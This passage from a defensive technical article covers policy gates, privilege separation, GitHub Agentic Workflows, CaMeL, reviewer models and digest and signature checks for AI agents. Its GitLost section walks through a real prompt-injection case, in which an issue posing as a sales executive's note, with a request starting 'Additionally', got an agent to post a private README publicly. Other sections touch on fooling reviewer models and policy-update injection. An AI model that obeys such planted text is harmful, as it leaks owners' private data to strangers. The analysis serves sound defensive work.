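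### Refusals, broad permissions and model-written rules

The most visible drawback of deny by default is that it blocks legitimate work. On a busy billing day the company might need 8 copies of `invoice`, and the gate would refuse the request. Each refusal should therefore include the reason and a way to reach somebody who can change the rule. When Progent blocks a call, by default it gives the agent the reason and a request to try another way. In the email example, this lets the agent finish the user's real task. The explanation could also help an agent that is following an attacker's instruction make a better request, but any new request still has to match a rule.

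Failing closed also makes the gate's own reliability more important. PayPal's gateway serves more than 12,000 developers and, according to Sasidharan and colleagues, is available 99.999% of the time. That is the company's own figure, but it suggests that failing closed need not cause constant interruptions. When a policy update fails to load, the gateway keeps using the last good version. This helps prevent interruptions, but it also leaves a permission the company has just withdrawn in force until the update loads.

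Permissions tend to grow in response to refusals. After the third complaint in a week, an engineer may replace `invoice` with a wildcard that matches every service. The complaints then stop, and the fail-safe argument no longer applies, because nobody reports being allowed too much. A well-engineered policy engine doesn't prevent this. Cedar's developers have proved properties of a formal model of the language and test the engine against that model, but users are still responsible for writing correct policies, and the engine will apply an overly broad rule exactly as written.

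The invoice company could record an owner and an expiry date for each permission, and remove permissions that no request has used for months. It could also compare old and new policies, as Progent does. The comparison would flag a change from 6 replicas to 400 as a widening of the policy, even if the change looked harmless among other edits.

Letting a model write the policy brings back some of the uncertainty that the policy was meant to remove. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its updates depend on a model correctly filtering out malicious instructions in tool results. As a precaution, Progent has the model decide whether an update is needed before it sees the tool's result, but the model must then read that result to write the update. The solver addresses much of this criticism when a careful person handles the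 approvals. The criticism still applies when the system approves every widening automatically, because the solver can detect that a policy has widened but cannot determine whether the change is appropriate.

Shi and colleagues tested three methods of attacking the policy updates, including planted text that asked the model to permit the tools the attacker needed. These methods raised attack success only slightly when every update that widened the policy was approved. This is encouraging, but a determined attacker would have other methods.

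Pasting a model's text directly into a policy is riskier still. In Cedar's example, a program builds a policy by joining pieces of text, one of which comes from outside. A short insertion can complete the rule early and turn the rest into a comment, leaving a policy that permits anyone to do anything. Templates with fixed gaps for values avoid this. The invoice service needs none of this machinery because its policy is short and rarely changes. A model might draft an edit, but people can write or review the whole policy by hand.

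### Trial runs

A trial run shows which requests a new rule would refuse before it takes effect. The gate evaluates the rule on real requests and logs the ones it would refuse, but lets them all through. PayPal calls this shadow mode and starts every new spending limit in it, so that a faulty limit doesn't cut off AI tools across the company. If a spending rule returns an error during the trial, the gateway only logs the error, but once PayPal enforces the rule, the gateway denies the request.

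Suppose the invoice company wants to cut its limit from 6 replicas to 4. It could keep enforcing the old limit while running the new one in trial mode for a month, since a two-week trial might miss the days when bills go out. If the log shows that the agent requested 5 replicas on those days, the company can keep the higher limit for them.

The log of a trial shows where a rule is too strict, but not where it is too loose, because a request that the rule wrongly allows looks like any other acceptance. An empty log may also mean that the rule never ran. Engineers therefore need to submit known-bad requests as well.

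During a trial, the new rule records refusals but does not block requests, so an attack that only this rule would catch goes through. That is acceptable when existing rules still apply. If the company has no working gate yet, a manager should approve each request by hand until enforcement starts. The trial also needs an end date and an obvious label in the log, because staff who see the recorded refusals may assume that the gate is blocking those requests.

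### Harm within the rules

An allowed action can still do harm, because the policy checks the fields of a request, not all its consequences. The list of reviewed images may include an old build with the rounding bug, or a build whose reviewer missed a planted reward like the game bot's. The agent could also make fifty permitted deployments in an hour and repeatedly interrupt the billing service. The example policy checks each request separately, so it would allow all fifty unless the gate supplied a count of recent deployments and a rule limited it.

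Shi and colleagues put attacks of this kind outside Progent's scope. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because the user did ask it to book a hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel listings could change them, and even a person wouldn't notice. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of permissions, but it means the 1.0% does not cover attacks that stay within the agent's permissions.

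Progent also doesn't check what an agent writes to people, so it can't stop a misleading message from persuading a manager to approve a deployment.

Narrow permissions still limit how far damage can spread. Under the example policy, the agent can't access the payment service or start 4,000 copies of anything. At worst, it can deploy a reviewed but unsuitable build of one service to production. Staff can replace that build within minutes, but they can't take back incorrect bills it has already sent.

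## Separating the model that proposes from the process that acts

A policy can refuse only the requests that reach it. If the coding agent held the deployment credential, it could bypass the gate, however narrow the rules were. Privilege separation prevents this by splitting a system into parts with different permissions, so that someone who takes over one part doesn't gain the powers of the others. The remote-login program OpenSSH has used this technique since 2002. A process with few permissions handles data from strangers, and a small separate process does the few things that need full control of the machine.

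The model writes a proposal in a fixed structure and has no credentials to carry it out. A separate program, which the model can't alter, checks the proposal and performs the action. The invoice company already works this way. If a stranger manipulates the agent, it can still propose the wrong image, but it can't log in to production and run commands there.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub has documented a design of this kind in unusual detail. Its Agentic Workflows, in preview since February 2026, run a coding agent on GitHub Actions. A developer describes the task in ordinary English and puts a block of settings at the top of the file. If the invoice company wanted an agent to answer issues (GitHub's name for bug reports and requests), the settings might be:

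```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [assigned]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
    max: 1
```

The agent starts when someone assigns an issue. It may read the code and issues and propose one comment. A compiler turns the file into several jobs, each with its own permissions.

The agent's job has read-only access. *Under the hood*, from GitHub, explains that the agent runs in an isolated container behind a firewall. A separate proxy makes the agent's calls to its model service, so the agent doesn't hold the key to that service. Another container holds the token for reading from GitHub.

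When the agent wants to post a comment, it calls a tool as usual. The program behind the tool checks that the proposed comment has the right fields and adds it to a file. It then reports success to the agent, although nothing on GitHub has changed. Once the agent has finished, its job uploads the file to GitHub's artifact storage, and a job with write permission downloads it.

That job takes each proposal through seven stages. They appear in GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft whose version 1.21.0 dates from 19 May. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.)

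| Stage | What the job does | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Schema | Checks that every required field is present and has the right type | Rejects the proposal |
| 2. Limits | Counts the proposals of each type | Rejects the whole batch |
| 3. Cleaning | Removes dangerous patterns from the text, such as malicious links | Rejects text it can't make safe |
| 4. Links | Compares links with the author's list of permitted sites, if there is one | Blanks out the link and continues |
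| 5. Target | Checks whether the agent may write to the repository it named | Rejects the proposal |
| 6. References | Replaces placeholders with real issue numbers | Rejects the proposal |
| 7. Action | Makes the change on GitHub | Reports an error |

A rejection at any of the first six stages keeps the proposal from reaching GitHub. If the maximum is one comment and an agent proposes two, neither is posted. The writing job also has its own narrow permissions. A job that creates issues can't write to pull requests, which limits the consequences of a mistake in its checks.

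Two of the defaults are looser than this design suggests. Stage 4 filters links only if the author has listed permitted sites. If the author omits the `safe-outputs` section, the compiler still adds permission to create one issue. Writing to another repository, however, is denied by default and requires an exact entry on a list.

### Isolation requirements and admitted risks

The whole arrangement depends on keeping the two jobs apart, for which GitHub sets four requirements:

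- The agent's process never holds a token that can write.
- Proposals travel only through artifact storage, never through environment variables, network connections or shared files.
- Each writing job asks for the fewest permissions that its type of action needs.
- The agent has no route to the writing job's credentials.

In set notation, the requirement on the agent's token is:

```
permissions(agent) ∩ {issues:write, pull-requests:write, contents:write, ...} = ∅
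```

A script can check this by reading the compiled file. It is much harder to check that the agent has no route to the credentials, because they can leak through a log, a forgotten file or the record of a running process. GitHub leaves that check to manual security audits. The flaw Microsoft's researchers found in Claude Code's GitHub Action was such a leak, through a tool for reading files. The draft also recommends a standard test suite for the specification, but none exists yet.

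GitHub announces five threats in the specification and then lists six. For each it states a risk that its defences leave in place:

| Threat | Main defences | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Limits, cleaning and an optional preview | The agent writes plausible but unsuitable content within its limits |
| Altered settings | A check for changes before the workflow runs | Someone who takes over the source repository can change any workflow |
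| Leaked credentials | Hiding known secrets and scanning for text that looks like one | New or disguised formats escape the scan |
| Exhausted resources | Limits on actions, time and file size | The agent still uses a lot within those limits |
| Writing to other repositories | A list of permitted repositories | The list is too broad |
| A poisoned cache, meaning bad data that one run leaves for a later one | Separate storage for each level of trust | Someone who controls the machine edits the stored files directly |

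Confidential material that contains no password or key is hard to place in this table. The credentials row covers secrets in a recognisable format, and the row on other repositories covers where the agent writes but not what it has read. If an agent read a private document and repeated it in a permitted comment, the leak would fall under the remaining risk of prompt injection, if anywhere.

### GitLost

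On 6 July 2026, Noma Security published an attack that did this. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and body and replied with a comment. Its agent could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

The researchers posted an issue that looked like a note from a vice president of sales. It made three numbered requests, which are reproduced in mcp.directory's *GitLost*, a secondary account. One was about the colour of a login page. Another asked for the contents of the README, the file that introduces a project, in the public repository `poc`. The last began with "Additionally" and asked for the README from the private repository `testlocal`. The agent answered all three in a public comment.

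The damage was nil, since the researchers owned both repositories and the private file held little more than the words "Developer test local". But the same route would have worked for any file that the agent could read. What makes the case instructive is that the system permitted every step:

1. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, which any outsider could have done.
2. Someone assigned the issue, which started the workflow as its settings required.
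3. The agent read the private file with a token that covered that repository.
4. The agent proposed one comment, the only kind of writing its settings allowed.
5. The writing job posted the comment on the issue that had started the run.

The agent never had a token that could write. Nobody forged a proposal or exceeded a limit, and the comment passed the check on targets because it went to the workflow's own repository. Privilege separation worked as GitHub designed it, but the private text still became public. This happened because the workflow combined a stranger's text, access to private data and the ability to write publicly, which the Rule of Two forbids.

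A rule that would have caught it has to compare the audience of the output with the audience of everything the agent has read. For an output o, and every source s that the agent read before writing it:

```
readers(o) ⊆ readers(s)
```

Everyone can read a public comment, but only members can read `testlocal`, so the gate would refuse the comment. It would also block a harmless reply about the login page if the agent had opened the private file first, because the gate can't trace words to their source. The published workflow had no such gate. According to mcp.directory, one guard limited which repositories the agent could read and another limited which actions it could take, but the second accepted any content. In *Under the hood*, GitHub promised controls that would depend on whether a repository is public or private, which sounds close to what was missing.

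Most headlines focused on the word "Additionally". Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the request without the word but complied when the word made it look like part of an existing task. That is plausible, but Levi gives no success rates with and without the word, and a model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. The accounts also disagree about which model was used. Expert Insights names GitHub Copilot, while the settings that mcp.directory reproduces specify Claude Opus 4.6.

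### Design flaw or misconfiguration

Several developers commented on the test issue that the researchers had caused the leak. They had created a token, given it access to private repositories and handed it to an agent that answered strangers. The settings file requested access only to its own repository, so the wider access must have come from that token. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* supports the developers' factual account. An agent can't read other repositories by default, and a developer who wants it to must set up a token.

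The opposing view is that a safe design should survive a predictable mistake. GitHub's own instructions for creating such a token offered "All repositories" as an option, and one broad token is less work than several narrow ones. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) adds that the model's behaviour now enforces part of the boundary, where older systems relied on code. In May 2025, Willison had already described a similar attack through GitHub's MCP server, in which a planted issue led an agent to reveal the names of a user's private repositories. He pointed out that the server combined private data, hostile text and a way to send data out.

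Both readings are partly right. The leak required the broad token, which only the workflow's owner could have granted. But once the token existed, no fixed rule stopped the system from copying private text into a public comment, so only the model's judgement could prevent it. The test can't show how many organisations run such a workflow. It also needed someone to assign the issue, and where staff do that by hand, a stranger would first have to persuade them to assign it.

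GitHub's response was muted. The researchers told the company before they published, and SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that they published with its knowledge. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* adds that GitHub did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site, and had not added a warning that Noma proposed for the documentation. But later accounts from Forkast News and from Kiteworks, a security vendor, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, state that GitHub did update its documentation. Forkast News also reports that GitHub issued no security advisory, which would fit if GitHub regarded the problem as its customers' configuration.

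The invoice company could avoid the problem by limiting each agent's token to one repository. To get help with both public issues and private code, it could run two agents that share neither tokens nor stored data. GitHub also offers a filter that hides items below a chosen level of trust from the agent. According to GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, a trusted member can make an item visible by reacting to it. A person then decides whether the agent sees a stranger's item, although a busy member might well have approved the note from the vice president of sales.

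### CaMeL

The audience rule is coarse because it treats everything the agent writes as containing everything it has read. CaMeL, a research design from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tracks individual values instead (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025).

CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request, but none of the material that the task will bring in, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and extracts answers from it, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Here is what the program might look like if the developer's instruction was to answer issue 153 from the public README:

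```
issue  = read_issue(153)
readme = read_file("poc", "README.md")
answer = quarantined_model("Answer from the README", issue, readme)
post_comment(153, answer)
```

The request about `testlocal` reaches only the quarantined model. That model may try to comply, but it can't open a file or add a line to an existing program. The stranger's text can change the value of `answer` but not which tools run.

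The interpreter also attaches labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. When it combines two values, it combines their labels:

```
sources(answer) = sources(issue) ∪ sources(readme)
readers(answer) = readers(issue) ∩ readers(readme)
```

Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. If the program had read the private README, only members would have been allowed to read `answer`, and a policy against publishing restricted values would have blocked the comment. A reply that used only public material would have gone through, even if the program had opened a private file for another purpose.

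On AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Progent, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks (67% in the first version of the paper) with what its designers call provable security, while an undefended system solved 84%. Seven points is a modest loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on either model resisting an attack. However, CaMeL guarantees only that the interpreter will enforce the policy, and somebody still has to write a good one. The guarantee also doesn't cover misleading text. A stranger could get the quarantined model to write a false answer, and if the policy allowed the comment, CaMeL would post it.

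In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL trusts the user's initial request and that information can still leak through side channels. For instance, a program might fetch a public page once for each unit of a secret number, and whoever runs the page could learn the number by counting the visits. For public issues, the trust in the initial request matters more. If a company passed the stranger's issue to the privileged model as the user's request, that model could write a program that read `testlocal`, and only the labels would prevent the leak.

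That mistake is plausible because an agent that answers issues is supposed to carry out some of the requests in them. A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ argues that the comparison with database attacks fails because user input to a database was only ever meant as data, while input to an agent is meant as instruction.

CaMeL also suits coding less well than it suits booking a hotel. A programmer reads an error message, decides what to try, and reads the next one. A plan written before anyone has seen the error can't contain the right steps, and letting the model revise the plan after reading the error lets untrusted text influence it again. CaMeL therefore seems better suited to short tasks with predictable steps, such as preparing a deployment request from a finished build, than to writing the fix.

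### A second model as reviewer

Fixed rules can count comments and match repository names, but they have trouble evaluating what a change does. For example, they can't detect whether a patch to the billing program gives a stranger an unearned discount. A second model can at least try to, and this is the best argument for including one.

GitHub runs such a reviewer by default. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that the reviewer starts after the agent finishes and before any job that writes begins. It receives the workflow's instructions, the agent's proposals and any code changes, and gives separate yes-or-no answers on whether it sees prompt injection, a leaked secret or a malicious patch. A single yes blocks all the proposals, as does a crash or a network failure, so the reviewer fails closed. A workflow's author can switch it off.

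Since an attacker can steer a reviewer too, a designer might hide the original issue from it. That helps only partly, because the agent's proposal may repeat the attacker's wording, and the reviewer then has less context for judging the proposal. GitHub's default adds a further problem by using the same AI engine for the agent and the reviewer. Suppose that an attack fools the agent 10% of the time and the reviewer 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would happen together in 1% of attempts:

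```
0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01
```

But if the wording that fools the agent always fools the reviewer too, the figure stays at 10%. Two copies of one model are likely to share many of their mistakes. An author can choose a different engine for the reviewer, which should reduce the overlap, though the same wording may still fool models from different companies.

mcp.directory reports that this reviewer was active in GitLost and still let the comment through. If so, the word "Additionally" may have had little to do with the failure. The private README contained no password, so it wasn't an obvious secret, and the reviewer may not have known that `testlocal` was private. Code could have looked up the repository's visibility without having to judge what the comment meant.

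Even a good reviewer model is ineffective if the code that reads its verdict is wrong. As of April 2026, GitHub's documentation included an example that sends the agent's output to Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as "safe" or "unsafe". The example accepts the output if the reply contains "safe". Since "unsafe" also contains that string, a workflow copied from the example would continue even after Llama Guard flagged an attack. Testing the workflow with one known-bad input would have exposed the mistake.

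A reviewer is most useful when it can refuse a proposal but can't grant anything. Its checks then add to the fixed rules, so an attacker who fools it gains only what those rules already allow. At the invoice company, a reviewer could compare each patch with the bug report and hold back any change to billing that the report doesn't explain. It would raise false alarms, which would take up some of the developers' time. But a reviewer might also have caught the hidden reward in the game bot, which would have passed the fixed checks on every field of the deployment request.

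## Content digests and what a match proves

The invoice company's gate checks whether an image's content digest is on the list of reviewed images. It doesn't inspect the program itself, so the review protects production only if that comparison is sound.

A hash function H computes a digest H(x) from any sequence of bytes x. With SHA-256 the digest always has 256 bits, which software usually writes as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, but changing even one byte gives a digest that looks unrelated to the original.

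There are more possible files than possible digests, so some different files must share a digest. Such a pair is called a collision. A cryptographic hash function makes these pairs too hard to find in practice, in two senses:

- Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs x and y with H(x) = H(y).
- Second-preimage resistance means that, given a particular x, nobody can feasibly find a different y with H(y) = H(x).

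For a good hash function with n-bit digests, finding a collision takes about 2^(n/2) attempts, and finding a second preimage takes about 2^n. An attacker who wants to replace an image that the company built without interference needs a second preimage. An attacker who can influence the original needs only a collision, because they could prepare a harmless build and a harmful one with the same digest, get the harmless one reviewed, and swap them later. Strangers can influence what a coding agent writes, so the gate needs collision resistance. SHA-1, an older hash function, no longer provides it. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. Nobody has published a collision for SHA-256.

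If the digest of the image about to run matches the one the build system recorded, the two images are, for practical purposes, the same bytes. The match doesn't show that those bytes are correct, safe or honestly produced. The build with the rounding bug has a valid digest, and so would a build containing a stranger's hidden reward.

### A sound check

A digest check has six steps:

1. Decide which bytes the digest must cover.
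2. Put structured data, such as a JSON request, into canonical form.
3. Compute the digest from the bytes themselves, without relying on a label that came with them.
4. Take the expected digest from a source that the proposer can't write to.
5. Compare the two full values, and refuse if either is missing or they differ.
6. Use the same bytes that the gate checked.

In outline, for a single file:

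```
data     = read(artifact)
expected = look up digest in trusted record
if expected is missing or malformed:   refuse
if SHA256(data) differs from expected: refuse
run(data)
```

The coding agent's request already contains a digest, but a match with that value would show only that the agent got the image it asked for, so the expected value has to come from the build system's list. A digest published beside a download has a similar weakness, because anyone who can replace the file can usually replace the digest too.

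The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published specification, fixes the order of fields, the spacing and the number format, so `4` and `4.0` come out the same. The gate must also reject duplicate fields. Given `"replicas": 4` followed by `"replicas": 400`, some parsers keep the first value and others the last, so the gate could check one number while the deployment program uses the other. Passing on the canonical bytes instead of the original text avoids such differences.

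*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes a system, KServe, that lacked most of this procedure. KServe runs AI models on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. Each time a new copy starts, KServe often downloads the model from an online storage address whose contents can change, and does not verify the bytes. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed putting the expected digest in the service's trusted specification. The component that downloads the model would compare the expected digest with the digest of the bytes it receives.

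As with an image tag, the contents at that address may change between an earlier check and the download, so the proposal checks the bytes where they arrive. It also keeps the model from starting if the checking program crashes or the evidence is missing, since an attacker who controls the storage could delete a signature file. This lets the same attacker stop new copies from starting, a drawback of failing closed that Kliukovkin accepts.

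Another program could still alter the downloaded model between the check and its use, because the model sits on a disk area that programs in the same group can share. Giving the model server read-only access doesn't stop the others from writing. If only the server restarts, it also rereads the stored files without a new check. Kliukovkin's design reduces this risk but still requires the company to trust the neighbouring programs.

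Hashing a large file can add very little time if it is done during the download. In Kliukovkin's test on one machine, downloading 140 GB took about 37 minutes. Computing SHA-256 during the download changed that by less than 0.1%, while computing it afterwards added 53% because the machine had to read the whole file from disk again. Either way, the model server has to wait for the final comparison. Kliukovkin did not measure signature checks.

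### Unlisted files, links and line endings

Many artifacts are folders, and a folder has no single obvious sequence of bytes to hash. Joining the files would lose their names and the boundaries between them. The usual solution is to list every file's path and digest in a manifest, then hash the manifest. Container images work this way too, and the digest in the invoice request is the digest of a short manifest that lists the digests of the image's parts.

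Every file in a manifest can match while the folder also contains a file that isn't listed. Suppose the billing program loads every file in its `plugins` folder, and the checker checks each file listed in the manifest. An attacker who adds `plugins/extra.py` changes none of the listed files, so the check passes and the program loads the new code. The checker must also refuse any file in the folder that isn't in the manifest.

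A symbolic link is a file that stores the path of another file, its target. If a tool hashes the stored path, the link's digest stays the same when the target's contents change. If the tool follows the link and hashes the target, the link may lead to a different file on the machine that later runs the program. The simplest rule is to refuse links in artifacts. If the build needs them, the checker can record each one as a link and require its target to be another listed file in the same folder.

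Line endings usually cause the opposite problem, a mismatch between files that look identical. Windows traditionally ends a line of text with two bytes and Linux with one, and Git, the version control program, can convert between them when it copies files to a developer's machine. A developer can fix the mismatch by converting the endings before hashing, but this is sound only if the pipeline then uses the converted file. If it runs the original, the digest doesn't cover the bytes being run, and an extra byte at the end of a line can break a Linux script.

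Model files are a subtler case of poor coverage. The widely used GGUF format stores a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, together with settings such as its chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text the model receives. A tool that makes these files can write a path from the local machine into the settings, which changes the hash of the whole file, so researchers comparing two copies sometimes hash only the weights. This is a reasonable way to check whether the weights match, but as a security check it would miss a malicious chat template. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack without changing any weights.

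### Short digests

People often shorten digests to make them easier to read. GitHub does this in its Agentic Workflows, whose agents can keep files in a cache between runs. Each workflow can have a guard policy, which sets, among other things, which users to ignore and how trusted the content must be. The system puts the policy's fields in a fixed order, sorts the lists and removes duplicates. It then computes the SHA-256 digest of the result and keeps the first 8 hexadecimal characters, such as `7e4d9f12`. This policy hash becomes part of the cache's name, so a run under a new policy doesn't pick up files saved under the old one.

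Each hexadecimal character carries 4 bits, so the policy hash has 32 bits and 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 possible values. The chance that one random policy change leaves the hash the same is about 1 in 4.3 billion. A collision somewhere in a large collection is much likelier, because every pair of policies is another opportunity. With k random inputs and N possible values, the chance of at least one collision is about

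```
P ≈ 1 − e^(−k² / 2N)
```

Setting P to one half gives

```
k ≈ √(2N ln 2) ≈ 1.18 × √N ≈ 1.18 × 65,536 ≈ 77,000
```

The table compares this with longer digests. The last column gives the average number of attempts needed to match one particular digest.

| Length | Bits | Inputs for an even chance of a collision | Attempts to match a given digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 characters | 32 | 77,000 | 4.3 billion |
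| 16 characters | 64 | 5.1 billion | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 64 characters | 256 | 4.0 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^77 |

A workflow that goes through 100 versions of its policy has 4,950 pairs of versions, so the chance of any accidental collision is about 1 in 870,000. That is low enough for noticing that a policy has changed.

An 8-character digest is not enough against somebody who chooses the inputs. At an assumed ten million hashes a second, 4.3 billion attempts take about seven minutes, and 77,000 take less than a hundredth of a second. The attacker could also easily produce variations, for example by adding invented names to the list of blocked users. Someone who can edit the policy can do worse things than confuse a cache, so GitHub's choice is defensible for this purpose. But if the invoice company identified reviewed images by 8 characters, an attacker could make a harmful image that matched one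 of them. A gate should compare all 64 characters, even if the screen shows only the first few.

As GitHub's draft is written, the cache could also restore files saved under a different policy, and a longer digest wouldn't prevent this. When no cache has the exact name, the system tries a series of shorter prefixes, ending with just `memory-`, and every new cache name begins with that prefix too. GitHub included it so that workflows could bring over older caches, and plans to remove it.

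### Signatures and provenance

A digest identifies bytes, and a digital signature also identifies who vouches for them. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the artifact's digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An expected digest must come from a trusted place, but a signature can be stored beside the artifact in untrusted storage, because an attacker without the private key can't make a valid one for different bytes. The gate only has to protect its record of which public keys to accept.

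Sigstore is an open-source project that makes signing easier. It lets a developer or build system sign under an existing identity, such as a login, without keeping a private key safe for years, and it records the signature in a public log.

Provenance answers a further question, how the artifact came to exist. in-toto, the framework for checking build steps, also defines a format for signed statements that attach a claim to a digest. For the invoice image, such a statement might contain:

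```
subject:   invoice image, sha256 3f9a1c7e...
claim:     built from reviewed commit 8c21 by the company's build system
signed by: the build system
```

If somebody attaches this statement to another image, the digests won't match. But the signature doesn't make the statement true. A compromised build system could sign a false account of what it did, just as a test report with a correct digest can describe a test that never ran. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) addresses part of this problem by grading how well a build process protects its provenance from forgery.

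A valid signature can also belong to an outdated image. An attacker who controls the storage could supply last month's invoice image, with the rounding bug and a genuine signature. Kliukovkin points out that a gate that accepts anything signed by the right identity would let this image through, along with a different product signed by the same team. He therefore proposes also checking the signed name and, where there is one, the version. He leaves open how the gate should decide that a version is too old.

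### The promotion gate

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes using such evidence to decide whether a model may enter a trusted environment for training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) or deployment. Its promotion gate uses two kinds of claim. Training claims cover the data, code, settings and equipment that produced the model. Release claims cover information users need, such as the file format, whether the package contains its own code, the results of security scans and the permissions the model needs. The supplier signs training claims as in-toto statements through Sigstore and ties them to the model's digest.

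The gate has three possible decisions: allow, quarantine or block. In one example, a team downloads a model from a public site. Nobody has signed it, and its file format can run code as soon as a program opens it. The gate does not load the file, scans the package for scripts and puts the model in quarantine. It also records what is missing, so the supplier could repackage the model in a safer format or provide a signature. If the team has a sandbox, it can load the model there, and an unexpected network connection would change the decision to block.

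Quarantine is useful because missing evidence is common and often has a harmless cause. Blocking every unsigned model would leave many teams with little to use. Quarantine is still deny by default, provided that no trusted system can reach a quarantined model and that release requires new evidence. If staff routinely release models because somebody is waiting for them, quarantine only delays their use.

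This is a position paper, and the gate has no published test results. Tan and colleagues plan to measure delays, false alarms, how often staff can tell from a quarantine record what to do next, and the share of attack-scenario steps that set off at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would do very well on that last measure, so the false-alarm rate will matter just as much. They acknowledge that neither digests nor scans can rule out a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour trained into the weights that appears only on a rare trigger.

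### Signed tool requests

The same methods can protect a single request. In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) turn each tool call by a model into a signed record, called a manifest, that contains the user's visible request, the details of the call and a timestamp. In their example, a model's request to use a financial risk tool, with permission to read and analyse, is valid for 300 seconds.

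A separate program puts the manifest in canonical form, computes its digest and checks it against a policy. If every rule passes, protected hardware signs the digest with a key that the model can't reach. The system verifies the signature before the tool runs and then adds the manifest to a log.

The log is a Merkle tree, in which the program hashes digests together in pairs until a single root digest remains. Changing any entry changes the root. Anyone with a trusted copy of the root can confirm that an entry is in the log by using one digest from each level, or about 16 digests for 50,000 entries.

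Jamshidi and colleagues submitted invalid manifests, including expired, altered and repeated ones, and then removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Configuration | Invalid requests accepted | Repeated requests detected |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.8% | 99.1% |
| No signing | 18.7% | 61.3% |
| No time check | 11.4% | 22.8% |
| No canonical form | 6.7% | 95.2% |
| No log | 1.9% | 98.5% |

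The large effect of the time check makes sense, because an old request still has a valid signature. Other figures are harder to explain. The system adds a manifest to the log only after accepting it, so removing the log shouldn't more than double the number of invalid requests it accepts. Leaving out canonical form should mainly cause it to reject valid requests. The workloads were synthetic, and the published table of settings still contains the instruction "specify actual implementation" beside the hash function. About a fifth of verifications failed, often because news of withdrawn keys spread slowly. The design is sensible, but these percentages are weak evidence of how well it would work elsewhere.

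Even a perfect version would sign a harmful request that the policy allowed. The signature shows that the policy program accepted that exact request. Tying a person's approval to a digest needs similar care.

### When honest copies differ

An artifact produced by processing something else may have no trusted digest to compare with. An independent party can then repeat the processing and compare the results. Software developers call this a reproducible build, and more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, now pass this test. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether it works for AI models.

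Companies that train models increasingly sign the original weights, but people who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits (for example, 4 instead of 16) to save memory. Often a third party makes this copy. That party can sign it, but it could sign a tampered copy just as easily, and the signature doesn't connect the copy to the original weights.

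In August 2026 Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and excluded two that had no model file. None of the remaining 198 recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the quantization and know what a mismatch meant. None recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, for which GGUF has no field. By the looser of two rules, 148 of the 198 had their weights and calibration data available. The missing records don't mean that nobody could reproduce the files, since someone willing to guess the environment can rebuild at least three of the main files in the sample.

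The environment matters because of rounding. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation, rounding only at the end, while others round after each step. With two significant figures, 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.12 gives:

```
rounding once:   1.44 + 0.12 = 1.56  →  1.6
rounding twice:  1.44 → 1.4,  1.4 + 0.12 = 1.52  →  1.5
```

The quantizing program, llama.cpp, searches for the best scale for each small block of weights. A tiny difference in rounding can make it choose another scale and store different bytes. Liu and Tsai quantized one model into four formats on an x86 computer and an ARM computer. Repeated runs on the same machine always gave identical results, but the two machines produced different files in every format except the one that doesn't use this search.

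Turning off the combined operation with one compiler setting made all four formats match across the two computers. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. The perplexity test covered only one model and format.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight published files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. They could reproduce one using only the information on the model's page. After they added the compiler setting and the exact format of each part of the model, seven matched on x86 and five on ARM. They never found the settings for the eighth, which came from an older release. Two more failed on ARM because blocks of zeros were stored as different bytes, although the bytes represented the same numbers. The calibration data also had to come from the publisher. When Liu and Tsai recomputed it for one model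 from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 parts.

A mismatch between two rebuilds therefore doesn't necessarily mean tampering. A gate should still refuse the file, because the digests don't show what differs, but it should log a mismatch rather than an attack.

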